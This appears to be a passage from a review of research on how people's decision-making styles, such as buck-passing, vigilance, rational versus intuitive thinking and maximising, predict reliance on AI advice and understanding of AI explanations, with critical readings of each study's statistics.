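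Researchers can measure reliance even when a decision has no right answer. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, 240 people ranked three comparable stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and then ranked them again. The researchers chose the AI's ranking independently of the participant's and varied it evenly, so a general liking for one stock could not be mistaken for deference. Among people who received arguments tailored to their circumstances and values, 59% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35% of the rest. Repeating the study with the GDMS given at the start would show whether avoidant people move further towards an AI's view than rational people do.

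Meissner and Keding's study shares a weakness with most research on the subject. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) notes that this research has mostly examined intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and has rarely observed people relying on AI in decisions that matter. Executives who say they would delegate to an AI might behave differently when they have to explain a loss to their board.

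### Food myths and passing the buck

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, recorded what people did as well as what they said. They used the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire, which grew out of a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann about how people cope with the stress of a hard decision. Three of its scales matter here:

- Buck-passing means leaving decisions to others ("I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me").
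- Vigilance means searching carefully before choosing ("I like to consider all of the alternatives").
- Hypervigilance means deciding in a rushed and anxious way ("I cannot think straight if I have to make a decision in a hurry").

Buck-passing overlaps with two styles in the GDMS. An item such as "I avoid making decisions" fits the avoidant style, and preferring to let better-informed people decide fits the dependent style. The Melbourne questionnaire also has a procrastination scale, but the researchers left it out because they could not give participants unlimited time to put off an answer.

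The 810 participants were volunteers from 69 countries, aged 12 to 90, with an average age of 31. Each imagined preparing a nutrition pamphlet for a children's health organisation and judged whether ten statements were facts or myths. They could answer at once or first ask to see ChatGPT's answer, and after seeing it they could open an explanation. The researchers had generated the answers in advance, so everyone who asked about a statement saw the same answer.

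The AI was right about six of the ten statements each participant saw. It wrongly classed "Pregnant women should be eating for two" as a fact, for example. The researchers warned participants that its suggestions might be inaccurate. By being selective about which suggestions to follow, participants judged 70% of the statements correctly on average, compared with the 60% they would have scored by always copying the AI.

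#### Looking at the AI's answer

On average, participants asked to see the AI's answer for 30% of the statements. Those with low buck-passing scores (more than one standard deviation below the mean) did so for 25%, compared with 33% for those with high scores (more than one standard deviation above it). Over ten statements, that difference is less than one extra request.

In the January 2026 revision of the paper, each additional point on the 0-to-12 buck-passing scale raised the odds of asking the AI by about 6% (b = 0.062). After the researchers controlled for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the increase fell to about 5% (b = 0.048) and was no longer statistically significant (p = .06). Part of the original link may reflect age or knowledge of nutrition, because young people and people who knew less about nutrition tended to score higher on buck-passing and also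 consulted the AI more.

Knowledge of nutrition had a much larger effect. People who rated their knowledge as average had about 80% higher odds of consulting the AI than those who rated it above average, which is roughly the difference between the bottom and the top of the buck-passing scale. Some people consulted the AI far more than others, but the three style scores together explained only 0.6% of the variation in whether people consulted it. Unmeasured differences between participants and between statements explained a further 46%.

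#### Reading time, accuracy and reported reliance

The table compares buck-passing with vigilance on everything Mei and colleagues measured. All figures are adjusted for age, education and knowledge of nutrition. The first four rows describe behaviour, and the last describes what people said about themselves.

| Outcome | One more point of buck-passing | One more point of vigilance |
|---|---|---|
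| Odds of asking for the AI's answer | +5% | +1% |
| Odds of opening the explanation | +3% | −1% |
| Time from opening the explanation to the final answer | −0.40 seconds | +0.53 seconds |
| Odds of judging a statement correctly | 0% | −1% |
| Odds of reporting a higher level of reliance | +9% | −2% |

Only the two differences in time and the 9% rise in reported reliance were statistically significant. Hypervigilance had no significant effect on any outcome.

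The differences in time are small. People who opened an explanation took 14 seconds on average to give their final answer. Those who scored one standard deviation above the mean on buck-passing took about 1.2 seconds less than average scorers, and those who scored equally high on vigilance took about 1.2 seconds more. Mei and colleagues interpret the extra time as closer scrutiny, which fits the vigilance items. But the measure covered all the time until the participant answered, so it also included hesitation and slow reading. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as below average took about four seconds longer than those who rated it above average, presumably because they found the judgement harder.

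Reported reliance has the strongest link with buck-passing. At the end, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they had relied on the AI. Among high buck-passers, 20% said they had relied on it most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low buck-passers. A company that used high buck-passing scores to identify its heaviest AI users would be wrong about four out of five of the people it picked, by their own account.

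This link is also the most open to doubt, because the same people supplied both the style score and the rating of reliance. Someone who thinks of himself as deferential may describe himself that way both times, whatever he actually did. Participants also answered ten of the 17 style questions before the task and seven after it, so their behaviour during the task could have influenced the score. A person who had just asked the AI about every statement might agree more readily that she likes to leave decisions to others.

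#### Right and wrong answers from the AI

Unlike the executives' decision, the food statements had correct answers, so the data provide evidence about appropriate reliance. When participants looked at a correct answer from the AI, high buck-passers judged the statement correctly 84% of the time and low buck-passers 85%. When the AI's answer was wrong, high buck-passers were correct 45% of the time and low buck-passers 49%. Each statement was either a fact or a myth, so anyone who was wrong after seeing a wrong answer had agreed with the AI.

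| | Agreed with correct AI answers | Agreed with wrong AI answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High buck-passers | 84% | 55% | 29 points |
| Low buck-passers | 85% | 51% | 34 points |

On these figures, high buck-passers were slightly worse at telling good advice from bad. This kind of interaction would matter most in practice, but the two groups did not differ statistically significantly in how they handled wrong answers. Participants also chose when to consult the AI, so the two groups may have consulted it about different statements. Nobody gave an answer before consulting it, so some of those who agreed with the AI probably already held the same view.

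In Mei and colleagues' data, buck-passers looked at AI answers a little more often than other people did, so they saw more wrong answers and more right ones. Their overall accuracy was no different from anyone else's. Mei and colleagues suggest that buck-passers are more susceptible to misinformation from AI, but their data show only that buck-passers see more of it. The researchers acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that they cannot tell whether buck-passers over-rely on AI.

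### Deferring compared with deliberating

Together, the two studies suggest that a habit of deferring decisions may predict reliance on AI better than a preference for reasoning or intuition does. Avoidant executives said they would delegate to the AI, and buck-passers consulted it more and reported relying on it more.

However, Meissner and Keding's results cannot support the comparison. They describe opposite effects of the avoidant and rational styles, but without coefficients we cannot tell which effect was stronger. If rational executives held back as strongly as avoidant ones delegated, the two styles would predict equally well.

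Mei and colleagues come closer to a test because they entered buck-passing and vigilance in the same analysis. Vigilance resembles a rational style, since both involve gathering information and weighing alternatives, although the questionnaire has no scale for intuition. Before the researchers added the other characteristics, the coefficient for asking to see the AI's answer was 0.062 for buck-passing, with a standard error of 0.025, and 0.015 for vigilance, with a standard error of 0.027. What matters for the claim is the difference between them. The two scales were almost uncorrelated, so a rough standard error for that difference is:

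√(0.025² + 0.027²) = 0.037

The difference is 0.047, about 1.3 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. Vigilance was also less likely to predict anything because participants' scores differed little. They averaged 9.4 out of 12, so most participants described themselves as careful. Buck-passing scores averaged 4.6 and were more spread out.

Buck-passing predicted people's self-reported reliance on AI better than vigilance did. Its advantage in predicting requests to see the AI's answer is uncertain, and the two were equally strong predictors of time spent after opening an explanation.

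*Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* reports evidence in the other direction. In its main experiment, 54 participants uncovered information about two options piece by piece and then chose between them. They could ask a chatbot to summarise their notes at any time. People with a more rational style on the GDMS requested more summaries (r = .36, p = .032), and neither the dependent nor the avoidant style correlated significantly with chatbot use. This evidence is weak because a correlation of .36 with that p-value implies a sample of about 36 people, and the researchers compared several traits with several kinds of use, so one significant result could be due to chance.

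The chatbot also restated people's own notes and did not recommend an option. People who wanted someone else to decide therefore had little reason to consult it, but people who like to organise the evidence had a reason to. A deferring style may predict use of an AI that supplies answers, while a rational style may predict use of one that helps people work out their own. This would explain why the results differ, but nobody has yet tested it by offering the same people both kinds of AI.

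Even a solid link with buck-passing might reflect something broader. Mei and colleagues point out that people who score high on it tend to find decisions stressful and to have little confidence in their own judgement, and either could lead someone to consult an AI. They did not measure personality either. *Incremental Validity of Decision-Making Styles in Predicting Real-Life and Work-Related Outcomes*, which does not concern AI, reports that the effects of decision styles on employed adults' outcomes shrank once personality was taken into account. Styles still mattered for several work outcomes, so personality did not fully explain their effects.

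### From volunteers to professionals

No direct replication of either study appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, and the food experiment may not carry over to executives. Older participants scored lower on buck-passing, with those aged 45 to 54 averaging 3.0 out of 12 and those under 18 averaging 5.6. Firms also seem unlikely to promote many people who hate making decisions. If nearly all executives score low, their scores will vary too little to predict much.

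Executives have a reason to defer that the volunteers lacked, because they can lose their jobs over a bad decision and could blame an AI for it. A deferring style could therefore matter more among executives than in an online quiz. But Mei and colleagues linked decision style to whether people chose to consult the AI, and many professional systems display a recommendation without being asked. A buck-passing doctor and a vigilant one would both see it, so the small difference in how often people look would disappear.

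The closest later study of professionals measured different traits. In *Mindfulness, creative self-efficacy, and communal-agentic orientation in human–AI decision-making*, Xavier, Hughes and Korunka (2026) asked 549 professionals in the United Kingdom to allocate a budget, then gave them input from an AI and let them revise the allocation. Only 28% changed it. Mindfulness, confidence in one's own creativity, and communal traits such as warmth and cooperativeness did not predict who would. The researchers had expected creative confidence to make people stick to their first decision, and communal traits might have made people more open to advice.

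Mindfulness and creative confidence did interact (p = .034). The link between mindfulness and revising tended to be positive among people with low creative confidence and negative among people with high creative confidence, but it was not significant within either group. The before-and-after design improves on a single question about investing because it shows who changed their mind. But the analysis ignored the direction of the change, so a professional who moved away from the AI's recommendation counted the same as one who adopted it.

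## Rational and intuitive users reading a model's explanations

In the budget experiment by Xavier, Hughes and Korunka, professionals saw an AI's advice and decided whether to revise their own figures. To do that well, a person has to understand what the advice means and why the model gave it. Developers add explanations to help with this, in a field called explainable AI. If rational and intuitive people read explanations differently, a style score could predict who understands a model, even if it doesn't predict who follows its advice.

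### One prediction explained in two ways

Suppose a bank's model puts an applicant's probability of default at 30%. The bank could show its loan officers either of two explanations:

- A list of contributions starts from the average applicant's 12%, adds 14 points for heavy debts and 9 for a short time in the job, and takes off 5 for savings.
- A set of similar cases shows the three past applicants who most resemble this one, two of whom defaulted.

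Style could affect understanding in several steps, starting with what an officer notices. Officers with a rational style are used to breaking a decision into factors, so they may read every line of the list, check that it adds up to 30 and see that debt counts for more than time in the job. Officers with an intuitive style are used to judging from an overall impression, so they may skim the list but recognise a familiar kind of borrower in the three cases.

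The officers use what they notice to form a picture of how the model works, and they apply that picture to the next applicant. Suppose this person has the same debts and savings as the last applicant but has held one job for years. Officers who studied the list can work out that the estimate should be about 21% if the other contributions stay the same, while those who saw the cases can only judge how closely the new applicant resembles them. If the bank swapped the explanations, the rational officers would have no weights to analyse, and the intuitive ones would have figures that they don't care to study.

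Researchers can measure how well users understand a model in two ways. Objective understanding is what users can show in a test, for example by predicting the model's estimate for a new applicant. Subjective understanding is how well users feel they understand the model.

There are two reasons to doubt this account. First, a style is a preference, and someone who dislikes columns of figures may still read them properly when the job depends on it. Second, the two explanations differ in content as well as form. Only the list gives the weights, so officers of every style might do better with it on a test about weights.

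### When tailoring would help

Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Cognitive Styles for Explainable AI*, examined how rational and intuitive styles affect people's understanding of AI models. They treated these as cognitive styles, whereas the Decision Styles Scale treats them as decision styles. They split 210 participants into groups that received different types of explanation, and concluded that designers need to tailor explanations to users' cognitive styles. Early results from their 2022 pilot, which measured both objective and subjective understanding, had shown substantial differences between people with different styles.

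The conclusion is a general one and does not assign a best type of explanation to each style. It also depends on a particular pattern of results. If rational people simply understood every explanation better, there would be nothing to tailor. Even an interaction between style and explanation is not always enough. Suppose the bank tests its officers with ten questions about the model and gets one of these two sets of average scores:

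| | List of contributions | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Result A: rational officers | 8 | 6 |
| Result A: intuitive officers | 6 | 8 |
| Result B: rational officers | 9 | 6 |
| Result B: intuitive officers | 7 | 6 |

Style interacts with the type of explanation in both results. With result A, the bank should give the two groups different explanations. With result B, the list is better for both groups, by three questions for rational officers and by one for intuitive officers, so the bank should give everyone the list.

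An experiment with 210 people can reliably detect an interaction between decision style and type of explanation only if it is fairly strong. With two explanations, each shown to half the participants, a style score would have to correlate with understanding at about .20 for one and −.20 for the other to give an 80% chance of a significant result. With four explanations and about 52 people per group, detecting a difference between any two would require correlations of about .27 and −.27. The meta-analysis by Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues found an average correlation of only .11 between a reflective style and correct decisions. An interaction large enough for such an experiment to detect would be surprising for a measure of style, and it would need to be replicated with many more people before a bank redesigned its software around it.

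### Which explanations people prefer

Preferences for explanations vary with cognitive style. *Preferences for AI Explanations* compared explaining a software agent's actions by its goal with explaining them by the information it acts on (its "beliefs").

A designer could explain an app's reminder to test one's blood sugar by citing a goal (keeping it in range) or a belief (that the user has just eaten). *Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) reports that people with a holistic style tended to prefer explanations that cite goals and people with an analytic style tended to prefer ones that cite beliefs, though preferring an explanation does not mean understanding it.

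Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, studied decision style and preferences on a larger scale, surveying 698 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each person read about one of six scenarios, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of the AI's decision. A complete explanation listed every factor. A counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the outcome, such as a higher income. Contrastive explanations compared the person with somebody who had the opposite outcome, or with their own past.

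Participants generally ranked the complete explanation highest, including for understandability and trust. People who read about the refused loan instead preferred the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant.

Decision style made much less difference. Ahn and Alikhani measured the five styles of the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS), apparently with one statement per style instead of the usual five. They registered the study in advance but asked open questions about style rather than making predictions. People with a more rational style reported slightly more motivation (.07, where 0 means no link), opportunity (.12) and ability (.07) to examine the decision. More avoidant people felt slightly less able to do so (−.11).

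These small links become tiny when they pass through another variable. Feeling able to examine the decision was only weakly linked (.09) to how understandable people found the counterfactual explanation. The indirect link from a rational style to understandability, through feeling able to examine the decision, is therefore .07 × .09, or about .006, which is practically zero.

Participants also ranked the explanations by how much each improved their understanding of the decision. This ranking was the strongest predictor of how they valued an explanation, but it was not significantly related to any decision style. That counts against a large effect of style on subjective understanding, although a single statement is a crude measure of style and could miss a modest effect. Ahn and Alikhani acknowledge that they did not test how well people actually understood the decisions.

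### Faulty explanations and birdwatchers

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did with explanations, but it studied verbal and visual styles, meaning a preference for words or for images, rather than rational and intuitive ones. The 136 participants rated statements about these preferences from 1 to 5. The researchers recruited them through birdwatching and conservation groups, and through Prolific among people whose work involved nature, science, the environment or animals.

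Participants identified the birds in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. For 69 participants, the explanation was a sentence about the bird's features. The other 67 saw the three photographs that the AI had found most similar. The AI was right about six of the 12 birds. Six of the explanations were faulty, three with right answers and three with wrong ones. A faulty sentence might give a species a grey head that it does not have, and a faulty set of photographs showed species other than the one the AI had named.

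The researchers predicted that style would change the effects of an explanation's format and of its correctness. They tested both predictions on three outcomes: switching to correct advice, keeping a correct answer despite wrong advice, and overall accuracy. Only one of the six tests supported a prediction. More verbal people were more accurate with sentences, and less verbal people were more accurate with photographs (p = .044). A similar pattern for keeping a correct answer missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = .081).

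This is the best evidence here for matching explanations to style, but it is weak. None of the predictions specified which style would do better with which format. If the six tests were independent and style had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about 26%. It would be higher if either the verbal or the visual score could confirm each prediction.

#### Visual style and reliance

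The researchers then looked for overall effects of style, which they had not predicted. More visual people switched more often from a wrong answer to right advice (p = .019). Spitzer and colleagues suggest that these people process images better and can therefore judge the advice better. But more visual people were also less likely to keep a right answer when the advice was wrong (p = .049), and better judges of advice would have kept their right answers more often. A simpler interpretation is that they moved towards the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. This would also explain why visual style had no significant effect on accuracy.

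#### The cost of a faulty explanation

In the bird experiment, verbal people who read sentences were right on 64% of the birds with correct explanations and 51% of those with faulty ones. Visual people who read sentences were right on 50% and 44%. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that faulty explanations harm verbal people most, which would mean that a format suited to someone's style also does more harm when its content is wrong.

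However, most of the verbal group's drop was there before anyone saw an explanation:

| Verbal people who read sentences | Right alone | Right with the AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with correct explanations | 44% | 64% | 20 points |
| Birds with faulty explanations | 35% | 51% | 16 points |

The birds with faulty explanations were harder for this group from the start, so the faulty explanations can account for only about four of the 12.5 percentage points by which its accuracy fell. The percentages also fit a group of 16 people, who would have gained 19 right answers with correct explanations and 15 with faulty ones. A difference of four answers among 16 people is too small to support a warning about verbal users.

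### Personality and experience

Khadar, Timma and colleagues (2025), in *Explain it Like I’m Me*, tested many user characteristics together. They recruited 149 US adults through Prolific, all of whom had scored at least 50% on a ten-question machine learning test. They recorded participants' age, gender, education and experience with AI, and gave them a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits. They did not measure cognitive or decision style, but the results are still relevant because style scores can overlap with personality, as the CoSI's planning score did with conscientiousness among Belgian students.

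Participants judged from census data whether each of eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. They then judged the same eight people again, this time with a model's prediction and a chart of how much each fact had raised or lowered that prediction. The model was right about four of the eight. On average, participants changed 34% of their answers. In 22% of cases they relied on the model inappropriately, either by changing a right answer to match the model's wrong one or by keeping a wrong answer when the model was right.

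Khadar and colleagues first used linear models, in which an outcome rises or falls steadily with a trait, to test demographics, experience and personality separately. None of the three sets significantly predicted how often people changed their answers or relied on the AI inappropriately. An earlier experiment on classifying hate speech had also found no effects of such characteristics, and its researchers warned of a "rabbit hole of personalization". With 149 people, a single trait would need a correlation of about .23 with an outcome to be detected reliably, so the results make strong effects unlikely but don't rule out weak ones.

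The researchers then explored statistical models that allowed for curved relationships and combinations of traits. Conscientiousness predicted how people's confidence in their answers changed, but the curve rose, dipped and rose again, a shape nobody had expected. In the models that combined all the characteristics, every significant result concerned trust or confidence, and none concerned changed answers or inappropriate reliance. If these results hold up, personality may predict how staff will feel about an AI model better than how they will use it.

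One characteristic, knowledge of machine learning, did predict behaviour when the researchers tested it on its own. People who scored higher on the machine-learning test showed inappropriate reliance less often. The fitted relationship was linear, but it was not significant in the earlier linear models, so it needs confirmation. It also involves knowledge that an employer can teach rather than a lasting style.

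According to their written comments, most participants in Khadar and colleagues' study compared the model's output with their own judgement. They were evenly split between those who looked at the output first and those who formed their own view first. A style questionnaire might predict which order a person uses, but the study's data cannot show whether rational and intuitive people differ in this.

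### The gist of a number

An early attempt to link individual differences to how people read model output came from fuzzy-trace theory, an account of how people remember and use information. It holds that people store both the exact detail of a number and its gist. A loan officer who reads a 30% probability of default might store "30%" along with "riskier than most" and "too risky for us". The gist depends on context, since 30% is alarming for a mortgage but might be ordinary for a lender that specialises in risky loans.

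According to the theory, people differ in how much they rely on exact detail. Numeracy, or skill with numbers, lets them use that detail, and need for cognition makes them willing to. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) therefore predicted that people with more numeracy, need for cognition and data science expertise would make better sense of a model's output.

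The participants were closer to real professional users than those in most of this research. Of the 38 people in the main analysis, 24 were experts in fields such as botany, conflict studies and counter-terrorism, and 20 already used AI tools at work. They tried prototype software that built predictive models automatically, and the experts worked with data from their own fields. They then rated statements about the software, such as that its results made sense.

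The researchers grouped traits whose scores were correlated. One group, made up of two numeracy tests and the Cognitive Reflection Test, predicted how well people felt they could make sense of the output. People who scored one standard deviation higher on this group rated their understanding about half a standard deviation higher, with a wide 95% range of about 0.06 to 1.00. The researchers also used an automated procedure to choose which variables to keep, which tends to make the remaining variables look more reliable than they are.

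The study presents this as support for the theory, but only part of the prediction held. A set of tests with right and wrong answers predicted understanding. Need for cognition, measured by a questionnaire about how much people like to think, fell into a different group with extraversion and conscientiousness. That group did not predict understanding, and neither did the group that included expertise in data science. If the same is true of the loan officers, the bank would learn more from a short arithmetic test than from asking whether they prefer facts or hunches.

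None of the traits predicted whether people felt able to explain how the software had produced its output, so people who can use a result may still be unable to say where it came from. The outcomes were all ratings, so it is unclear whether numerate people understood more or just felt more at ease with numbers.

### From lay readers to professionals

Lay participants often read explanations for a different purpose from professionals. Ahn and Alikhani's participants imagined that an AI had made a decision about them, and the counterfactual explanation may have been popular because a refused applicant wants to know what to change. It may be of little use to a loan officer, who wants to know whether the estimate is right. Khadar and colleagues' sample included nurse practitioners and IT professionals, but guessing incomes from census data was not their job. Professionals also see the same kind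 of explanation hundreds of times, so they may learn to read a format easily even if it puts them off at first.

Professionals can also check an explanation against what they already know, and the bird experiment shows how much this matters. Spitzer and colleagues used a quiz to divide participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Some of the experts were hobbyists, so the groups reflect knowledge rather than occupation. The AI alone was correct on 50% of the birds.

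| | Right alone | Right with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts who read sentences | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts who saw photographs | 8% | 43% |
| Experts who read sentences | 48% | 57% |
| Experts who saw photographs | 46% | 55% |

The non-experts could identify hardly any birds on their own, so nearly all their right answers came from the AI. They had little basis for rejecting its answer, however well the explanation suited their style. Only the experts did better than the AI, because they could combine its answers with their own knowledge. A study of lay people may therefore miss effects of style that appear only in people who know enough to disagree with the AI.

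A convincing explanation could still mislead the experts, however. When the AI was wrong, experts who had started with the right answer kept it only 29% of the time if all three photographs showed the species the AI had named, compared with 57% if the photographs showed other species. The mismatch seems to have made them doubt the AI's answer, while matching photographs made it look well supported.

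Experts switched to right advice more often when the explanations were photographs, and non-experts did so more often when they were sentences (p = .040). The researchers had predicted that expertise would change the effect of format, but not in which direction. A hospital or bank that chose its explanation format by testing lay people could therefore give its specialists the worse format, even if it matched every explanation to the reader's style.

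## Maximisers and algorithmic recommendations

Even someone who fully understands an AI's explanation may prefer to find the answer alone. Maximisers, who hold out for the best option, could plausibly be either unusually keen on algorithms or unusually resistant to them.

Suppose a purchasing manager needs a packaging supplier, and her software compares 4,000 firms and recommends one. If she wants the best supplier, she should welcome this, because she could look at only about 20 herself. But she may not believe that a supplier is the best until she has seen the others, or she may take pride in finding it. In either case, the recommendation cuts short a search she wanted to make.

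The first prediction depends on the maximiser's goal of finding the best option, and the second on her attachment to searching. A manager who compares suppliers only because she knows no other way to find the best one could happily leave the comparing to software. Researchers disagree about whether a maximisation scale should measure high standards, searching or both, so two studies of "maximisers" may be testing different predictions.

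In an online experiment summarised in TU Dresden's *New Publication in the Journal of Behavioral Decision Making* (2025), participants received advice from algorithms that favoured either trying new options or sticking with ones that had worked well before. Participants did not prefer the advice that matched their own tendency. The experiment concerned exploration rather than maximising, but its result weakens the idea that maximisers will like an algorithm because it searches as widely as they do.

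### Choosing a cheese

Kim (2023), in *Maximizers' Reactance to Algorithm-Recommended Options*, predicted that maximisers would resist algorithmic recommendations because they see their choices as an expression of who they are, and an algorithm that chooses for them would threaten their sense of self. Kim measured this resistance as reactance, the irritation people feel when something restricts their freedom to choose.

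Kim ran two studies with participants from Prolific. Both used the seven-item Maximizing Tendency Scale, which measures high standards but not searching. In the first study, 151 people rated statements such as "Because of algorithm-recommended options, I often feel very restricted as a consumer" from 1 to 7. They also rated their preference between leaving choices entirely to an AI algorithm (1) and making them entirely themselves (7).

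In the second study, 100 people imagined visiting a cheese website. Kim randomly assigned some of them to find a cheese they really liked, which made the choice enjoyable for its own sake. The others gathered information about cheeses, so that choosing one was only a means to an end. Everyone saw the same ten cheeses, with details such as milk type and flavour. They then learned that the website's AI could recommend a cheese. They rated how likely they were to use it and how disturbing and intrusive they found such recommendations.

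| Correlation of maximising with | Reactance | Willingness to use the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms in general | .26 | .01 |
| Choosing a cheese to enjoy | .36 | .09 |
| Choosing a cheese to learn about cheeses | −.10 | .04 |

Only the first two correlations with reactance were statistically significant, and both were modest. In the first study, differences in maximising accounted for about 7% of the variation in reactance. Someone one standard deviation above the average for maximising would have a reactance score of about 3.9, just below the neutral midpoint of 4. Typical maximisers therefore did not feel that algorithms restricted them, but they rejected the idea less firmly than satisficers did.

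The contrast between the two cheese tasks is less certain, because the interaction was only just significant (b = 0.56, SE = 0.28). Besides their purpose, the tasks also differed in how useful a personalised recommendation would be. It would suit someone looking for a cheese she will like, but would be of little use to someone who wants to learn about cheeses in general. Maximisers in the second group may have shown no reactance because the recommendation would not have done their task for them.

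The last column of the table matters more for predicting reliance. Maximisers had more reactance, and people with more reactance were less willing to use the algorithm, but maximisers were no less willing overall. Kim's conclusion that maximisers are less willing to adopt algorithms because of their reactance therefore goes further than these data support.

This is possible because something else offset the reactance. Among people choosing a cheese to enjoy, each extra point of maximising was associated, through reactance, with 0.24 points less willingness. Among those with equal reactance, each extra point was associated with 0.36 points more willingness (95% range −0.01 to 0.73), for a net 0.12 points in the algorithm's favour. In the first study, the corresponding figures were 0.13 points towards choosing for oneself and 0.14 towards the algorithm, so they cancelled out almost exactly.

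The part of the results that favoured the algorithm was not significant in either study, so it could be due to chance. But this pattern would appear if both predictions were right. The purchasing manager may resent the recommendation and use it anyway, because she wants the best supplier.

### Building a retirement portfolio

In *Embracing AI Advisors for Making (Complex) Financial Decisions*, Silber, Hoffmann and Belli (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. They primed people to maximise, briefly putting them in that frame of mind, and then measured how willing they were to use an AI adviser to build a retirement portfolio.

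Maximising made people see algorithms as more effective. People who saw algorithms as more effective showed less algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use algorithms even when they outperform people) and so were more willing to use the AI adviser.

The lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *How and Why a Maximizing Decision-Making Style Affects Individuals’ Financial Well-Being* (Silber, 2025), contains a version of this work. It reports an experiment with 140 participants and a survey of 276, and concludes that maximisers are more likely to use AI advisers. Silber's explanation is that such advisers suit people who like thorough evaluation and have high standards.

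Silber's abstract gives the direction of these results but not their size, and the effects need not have been large. In a survey of 276 people, a simple correlation of about .12 or more is statistically significant. If the experiment had two equal groups, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation would have been enough to reach significance.

The experiment also supports some steps of the explanation better than others. If people were randomly primed, the priming can explain why one group rated algorithms as more effective. But each participant rated effectiveness, aversion and willingness, and someone who dislikes algorithms would answer all three negatively, so the order of the steps is an assumption. Kim's claim that reactance reduces willingness has the same weakness, and participants in the cheese study seem to have rated their willingness before their reactance.

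### Task, priming or scale

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Kim's clearest finding is about irritation, whereas Silber and colleagues' is about willingness. Kim found no link between maximising and willingness, and Silber and colleagues found a positive one, but a small positive link could have produced both results. With 151 participants, Kim's correlation of .01 has a 95% confidence interval of about −.15 to .17, which includes .12, a correlation that would have been significant in Silber and colleagues' survey.

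If the difference is real, the type of task is the most plausible explanation. Kim found reactance only when people chose something to enjoy, and few people choose a pension fund for enjoyment. This would explain why maximisers did not resist the AI adviser, but not why they welcomed it, because Kim's maximisers were no keener on the algorithm when they chose something for a practical purpose.

Maximisers may welcome an algorithm only when it can do something they cannot. They can compare ten cheeses on one web page and choose according to their own taste, but building a portfolio can involve thousands of funds and calculations that most savers could not do by hand. Maximising may also be more useful in financial decisions. Silber, Hoffmann and Belli, in *When “good enough” is not good enough*, found that maximisers tended to have better financial well-being, although maximising generally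 goes with lower well-being.

Priming cannot be the whole explanation, because Silber's survey used none and its results pointed in the same direction as the experiment's. But priming people to think about the best outcome may make an optimising tool seem right for the job, whatever their usual style. A bank could therefore use the experiment to decide how to advertise an AI adviser, but not to predict which clients will use one. The survey is better evidence for that prediction.

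The choice of scale does not explain the experiment's result either, since the maximising style was produced by priming rather than measured with a questionnaire. It could explain part of the difference between Kim's results and Silber's survey. However, Kim found reactance with a scale that measures only high standards, although resistance was expected from people who want to search for themselves. This finding fits Kim's argument about identity, because people can see their choices as part of who they are without enjoying the search. Whether people who like searching resist algorithms remains untested.

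A stronger study would measure high standards and searching on separate scales, then let each participant use an algorithm for both an enjoyable choice and a financial one. It would also record what participants did. Kim measured willingness instead, without giving participants a recommendation, and Silber and colleagues also measured willingness.

Such ratings can mislead. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* describes a meta-analysis in which people strongly preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but less so when they only had to evaluate it. A maximiser who likes the idea of an AI adviser may therefore hesitate to follow its advice to move her own savings. Kim suggests measuring the weight of advice to test whether maximisers actually rely less on algorithms.

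### Patients who want more testing

Medical maximising is a different trait, despite the similar name. Medical maximisers prefer active treatment and extra tests, while medical minimisers would rather wait unless treatment is clearly necessary. A medical maximiser may want the doctor to do more without comparing any options.

Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that they had been scanned for lung cancer. Participants read the result from a radiologist alone, or from a radiologist and an AI that either agreed or disagreed. When they disagreed, one might report a 7-millimetre nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommend another scan in six months, while the other might report a 9-millimetre nodule with a 5–15% risk and recommend further imaging at once.

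Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6. They also answered two questions about medical maximising, one on whether they leaned towards waiting or taking action, and the other on whether they leaned towards doing only what is necessary or everything possible. The researchers classed 650 of them as maximisers, 302 as minimisers and the remaining 654 as neutral.

Average agreement was lowest when the radiologist recommended less testing than the AI, at 4.01, and was between 4.55 and 4.63 in the other three groups. The table shows how far maximisers and minimisers differed from neutral participants when the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

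| Agreement with the radiologist, compared with neutral participants | Maximisers | Minimisers |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | +0.82 | −0.43 |
| Radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | −0.47 | +0.14 |

All of these differences were statistically significant except the last. Maximisers tended to favour the advice to do more testing, whether it came from the radiologist or the AI. When the radiologist recommended more testing, they were more willing than neutral participants to go against the AI. When the AI recommended more, they were less willing than neutral participants to accept the radiologist's view. A study of only the first situation might have suggested that maximisers distrust AI, and a study of only the second that they trust it more than doctors.

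Medical maximising had no significant effect on agreement when the radiologist worked alone or when the AI agreed with the radiologist, even though the recommendation in both cases was to wait six months. Maximisers objected to waiting only after the AI had recommended immediate tests. The AI's recommendation also raised the share of all participants who chose immediate tests, from 37% when the radiologist alone recommended waiting to 52% when the radiologist recommended waiting despite the AI's advice.

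A second human radiologist might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not establish which reading of the scan was right, so it cannot show whether maximisers or minimisers used the AI better. Participants answered the two questions about medical maximising after reading the results, which may have affected their answers.

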